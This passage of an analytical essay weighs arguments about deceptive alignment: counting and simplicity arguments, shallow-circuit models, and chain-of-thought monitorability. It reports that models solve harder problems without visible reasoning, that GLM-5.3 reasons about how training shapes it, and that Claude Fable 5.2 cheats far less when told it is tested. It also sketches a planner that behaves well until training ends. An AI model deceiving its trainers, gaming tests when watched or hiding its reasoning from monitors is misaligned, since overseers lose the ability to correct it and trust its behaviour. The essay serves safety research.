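The plan also works only if performing well in training protects the system's goal. Training adjusts a network's parameters even when the network performs well, so the goal could drift however hard the system tries to protect it. Carlsmith treats this as an open question. If the score is already as high as it can be, changing the goal can't raise it, so the goal may stay the same. But if the circuits that store the goal also have other functions, training that improves those functions may change the goal anyway.

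### Simplicity and speed

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger compared three kinds of system that score equally well in training. The first contains a full description of what training rewards. The second contains only a reference to it, much as "the winner of the next election" refers to a person without naming them, and uses its world model to work out what the reference picks out. The third, the deceptive kind, has some other lasting goal and works out that it should score well for now.

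Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to fully describe what training rewards, and that the world model contains about a million concepts. Then 20 bits are enough to refer to any one concept (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

| What the system stores as its goal | Bits for the goal | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A full description of what training rewards | 10,000 | how to achieve it |
| A reference to what training rewards | about 20 | what that is, and how to achieve it |
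| A reference to something else | 20 or fewer | the same, and why scoring well serves its own goal |

Most of the saving comes from referring to a concept in the world model instead of describing it again. A system whose only goal is what training rewards gets nearly all of that saving. A deceptive system can save a little more if its goal is an especially simple concept, but 20 bits is not much more than one 16-bit parameter, in a network that may have a trillion. Carlsmith also suspected that the savings from simpler goals would be small. A limit on size therefore gives a reason to expect goals that rely on the world model, but very little reason to expect them to differ from what training rewards.

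Hubinger and Carlsmith both count speed as an argument against expecting a deceptive system, because such a system has an extra inference to make. The size of this disadvantage depends on where the inference happens. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a task and spends 20 of them on its long-term interests, the inference takes up 0.2% of the reasoning. If the model has to answer in one pass through 100 layers, and the inference takes up five of them in sequence, that is 5% of the layers. Even that may be no disadvantage, because an ordinary transformer runs all its layers every time, and the inference does harm only if it displaces useful work.

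A deceptive system could save reasoning time by storing its conclusion, "do what scores well", as a habit, without changing its behaviour in training. If training replaced all the reasoning with this habit, the system would have no way to detect that training had ended, and it might go on doing what scored well. Pressure for speed can therefore remove the deception along with the reasoning, unless the system keeps some rule for when to stop behaving well.

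### Counting goals

The simplicity argument usually comes with a *counting argument*. Many different lasting goals would lead a system to behave as training rewards, but few of them match what the developers want. If training picks more or less at random among systems that score equally well, it will probably pick a deceptive one. In the example, nearly any of the million concepts could be a deceptive system's goal, but training rewards only one.

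Carlsmith called his version of the argument "hazy" because he couldn't say how training weights the possibilities. It was still a large part of why he estimated about a 25% chance of scheming if developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has learned to sort images into ten categories and now sees 1,000 new ones. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the new images, all compatible with perfect results on the old ones, and fewer than one in 10²²⁰ of these gets at least half of the new images right. If they were all equally likely, we should expect the network to do no better than chance. Real networks get most new images right, so training evidently doesn't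 make all the labellings equally likely.

Belrose and Pope also argued that a network has tendencies to behave in various ways, and that "goal" is a loose description of those tendencies. They rejected the idea that a system has a slot for a goal, which training fills with one of many candidates. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger replied that the image example should count programs or parameter settings rather than the functions they produce, because far more of them produce any given simple function than any given complex one. A standard method gives an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose a rule that labels images correctly takes 2,000 bits. A list of the labels of 1,000 old images takes about 3,300 bits, since each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. All the programs that begin with this list, whatever they do with new images,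 then have a combined weight about 2¹³⁰⁰ times smaller than the rule's. This method correctly predicts that networks generalise, for the same reason that limits on size exclude lookup tables.

This defends counting as a method, but not the conclusion about deception. Applying the method to goals requires knowing how many bits each kind of system takes in a real network, and nobody has measured that. For example, a system that constantly uses the concept of what training rewards might be able to refer to it in ten fewer bits than the typical alternative. The weight of that goal would then rise by a factor of about a thousand, enough to offset a thousand rival goals.

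Researchers test image networks on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures. A deceptive system would also do well on new tasks from the same source as its training tasks, because it would be trying to. Generalisation in image networks is therefore strong evidence against systems that fail as soon as the examples change, but it hardly helps distinguish an honest system from a deceptive one.

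The objection to goal slots is harder to answer. If a network contains a collection of tendencies and no single stored objective, counting the objectives it might store is irrelevant. The theorems about tables and world models do not show that a capable network must store a single objective.

### A model made of shallow circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, the March 2026 post, uses a picture of this kind to argue for optimism. It starts from the limited depth of one pass through the model. GPT-3 (2020) works with lists of 12,288 numbers. Adding up such a list in pairs takes 14 rounds, and each of the model's 96 layers does several sums of about this size in sequence. A full pass therefore takes several thousand sequential elementary steps, which isn't many for a program that is supposed to model the world, generate plans and compare them.

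If the network instead picks among a huge number of small circuits, as the post proposes, it can be capable without being a strong optimiser. Strong optimisers search hard for ways to satisfy an objective, and they tend to find extreme ones that nobody intended. Picking a ready-made circuit takes much less search while the system runs, because most of the search happened during training.

If so, making a model safe would mostly mean finding the bad circuits and weakening or deleting them. Safety training does this by rewarding some answers and penalising others. Developers might not use enough computation to reach every circuit, but the post treats this as a real but lesser problem because the model wouldn't be working against its developers.

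The post estimates that a model with a trillion parameters might hold fewer than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) circuits, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all of them, but it calls this number extremely speculative. At 16 bits per parameter, such a model has only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is less than a sixtieth of a bit per circuit if there are a quadrillion circuits. If each circuit needed even 100 bits of its own, the model could hold at most 160 billion. A smaller number of circuits helps the post's argument, because training would have fewer to check.

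Even with only 160 billion circuits to choose from, however, a task that uses ten in a row can draw on about 10¹¹² sequences, and no training process could try more than a tiny fraction of them. So the argument works only if a sequence of well-behaved circuits is itself well behaved. Commenters on the post doubted this. One asked what it would mean for a circuit to be aligned if all it does is add numbers or recall a fact, since an addition circuit is equally useful for a household budget and a fraud. Another argued that, because shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program, correcting them one by one would make a model reliable only in situations similar to those in its training.

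Other objections concern depth. The post treats the roughly ten bits in each token as a bottleneck, but a transformer can also read its internal results from earlier positions. In GPT-3, these results are 2 × 12,288 numbers per layer for each position, or about 390,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

Unlike the tokens, this wider channel limits how long a chain of reasoning can be. A result from layer 40 can reach only layer 41 and above at later positions, so a chain that uses only internal results must end at the top layer. A written token re-enters at the bottom, so the next pass can use all 96 layers to build on it. A model can combine the two, using internal results for detail and tokens to extend the chain.

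A limit of ten bits per token doesn't prevent long calculations either. An arrangement of the five shuffled cups fits into a single token, and a plan that takes 1,000 bits to record needs about 100 tokens. This is a nuisance, as one commenter put it, but people also manage with a small short-term memory.

The post concedes that long written reasoning could make its whole argument moot. It also mentions the obvious objection to its optimism, which is that models were only then becoming real agents and the trouble would show by the end of 2026 or in the five years after.

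### Harder problems without written steps

If a model has to write out its complicated reasoning, people can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that this gives developers a rare chance to notice an intention to misbehave, but warned that the chance might not last. It depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything, and that amount has grown quickly.

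Researchers at OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models were better at reasoning without written steps when they had lower *perplexity* after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A plausible explanation for the finding is that text often gives an answer straight after a question, so predicting it well means finding the answer in a single pass. Some changes in architecture also helped.

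The same study measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link with perplexity and called on all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

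The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported similar changes in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most.

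The minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, not how many steps the model took. A student may spend half an hour trying methods that don't work, while a network with enough stored knowledge recognises the right one immediately. The result is therefore compatible with a large store of shallow circuits and isn't evidence of a long hidden search. But it undermines a practical conclusion that people might draw from the shallow-circuits picture, that any difficult thinking must leave a trace in the text.

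Architecture may be part of the reason. draganover cites press reports that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running 30 layers four times gives a depth of 120 layers with the parameters of only 30. Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture that small circuits can't be learned optimisers depended on circuits having no loops. A looped network can use the same parameters for each step of a search. The number of repetitions still limits its depth, but counting only its layers would underestimate that limit.

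### Reasoning about training

The remaining question about deceptive alignment is whether real models ever connect what they know about training with what they do. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that one model does. While reading transcripts from standard tests of the Chinese language model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally wrote about how its actions would shape future models. For instance, it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations, and then took this into account. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and nobody had tried to elicit the behaviour.

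Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. A deceptively aligned system would need it, because it has to predict what training will do to its goal. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 appeared to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. If so, it wasn't trying to deceive them, although it could have been wrong about what they wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could also protect a bad goal.

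The finding supplies evidence for a step in the case for deceptive alignment that theory alone couldn't establish. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to think about later updates, and no theorem shows that a capable model must think about them, but GLM-5.3 sometimes did. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about how tasks work as tests, both of which reinforcement learning can encourage. If they are right, the model extended a habit that was rewarded within episodes to what comes after them.

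It is much less clear that GLM-5.3 has a lasting goal. A model may write that it wants to stay honest in future because it has a stable objective, or because its training text contains many passages about AI systems that want the same thing. The first explanation would be more likely if the same concern appeared in many unrelated situations, or if changing the model's beliefs about training changed its behaviour to match. In their o3 study, Højmark and colleagues did something similar for beliefs about the grader.

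A smaller experiment shows how ambiguous such changes can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task they could complete by cheating, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a test of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheats without the line | Cheats with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
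| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model evidently responds to the information that someone is testing it. It may reason about what the testers want, or it may have learned a simple rule to be careful when a prompt mentions a benchmark. Either would produce these numbers. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task.

### Harm without a goal

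A system can be dangerous even if it has no goal. Suppose the planner whose goal is the red cell can see a lamp that is on during training and off afterwards. It goes to the blue cell when the lamp is on and to the red cell when it is off. Someone could run this planner from all 100 cells, with the lamp on and off, and store its moves in a table of 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 bits. The table has no goal, no model of training and no intention to deceive anyone. A system that follows it would still behave perfectly until training ends and then go to the red cell, as the planner would.

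Someone could also train a network on the planner's moves, and the network might learn the two rules "towards blue when the lamp is on" and "towards red when it is off". This case is more realistic because developers often train one language model on the output of another. The copy may learn the original's behaviour without learning the reasons for it.

The three systems come apart in situations that the copying didn't cover:

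| New situation | Table | Two rules | Planner with its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new wall blocks the usual route | walks into it | may get stuck | finds another way |
| The lamp fails during training, and other evidence shows that training continues | goes to red | goes to red | goes to blue |
| Training corrects the behaviour in one cell with the lamp off | changes one entry | probably changes in every cell | may change its target, or only its view of what the lamp means |

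The table and the two rules are less dangerous than the planner in one respect, because they can't find new ways to reach the red cell when someone blocks the old ones. A lamp failure would also expose them. But correcting a table means fixing every bad entry, and untested entries stay unchanged. The planner is the best of the three at finding new routes and the hardest to judge from a single correction.

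*against llm reductionism* objects to describing language models as "just" look-up tables or pattern matchers, because the word "just" implies further conclusions that may be false. One is that the models can't cope with anything new. Another is that they are harmless. If *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* were correct, a model would scheme successfully only in situations similar to ones in its training data. But that data includes a lot of fiction and technical writing about AI systems that scheme, so some danger would remain.

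Belrose and Pope's doubts about goal slots have the same limitation. If networks have only tendencies, a deceptive goal is unlikely, but a tendency to behave differently under observation could still cause harm. Fable 5.2's results would be a reason for concern whether a goal or a tendency produced them.

### What a safety argument can use

A system's size can rule out a lookup table, but it is weak evidence about goals. A network that handles far more situations than it could store must be doing something other than retrieval, but it may be following heuristics or pursuing a goal that someone gives it. Small size is also little reassurance, because a goal takes about 20 bits in a system that already has the concepts. It would help only if the system were too small to represent its own training, which is reasonable to claim about a maze planner or the taxi network, but not about a language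 model trained on much of the internet.

Success at a wide range of tasks is evidence that a system has information about the world those tasks take place in. Arguing from this to deceptive alignment requires separate evidence that the system represents its training, that its goal persists across episodes, and that it acts on the connection between the two. Some of GLM-5.3's written reasoning is evidence of that connection. Good behaviour in training can't rule out deception, since a deceptive system would behave well there too. Tests that change what a system believes about its situation are more informative, provided the system accepts the new belief.

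The most direct argument for safety is based on architecture. If a harmful plan takes more sequential steps than a model can do in one pass, the model has to write part of the plan down, where people or software can look for it. To rely on this, a developer needs to know the real depth of the network, including any loops, and whether it carries hidden results from one step to the next. The developer also needs a current measurement of how much the model can do without writing anything down, because this can't be calculated for a particular network from the theorems about fixed-depth networks. The measurement soon goes out of date, as the rise from 6 minutes to 40 shows.

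The model's written reasoning also has to reflect what it is doing. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which reports that the model's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs.

Even with good measurements, the argument from depth applies only to long plans. A model may need thousands of steps to work out how to take over a company's network, and it would probably have to write many of them down. But the planner in the maze needed only three or four steps, few enough to fit into a single pass, to work out that it should behave well until training ended.
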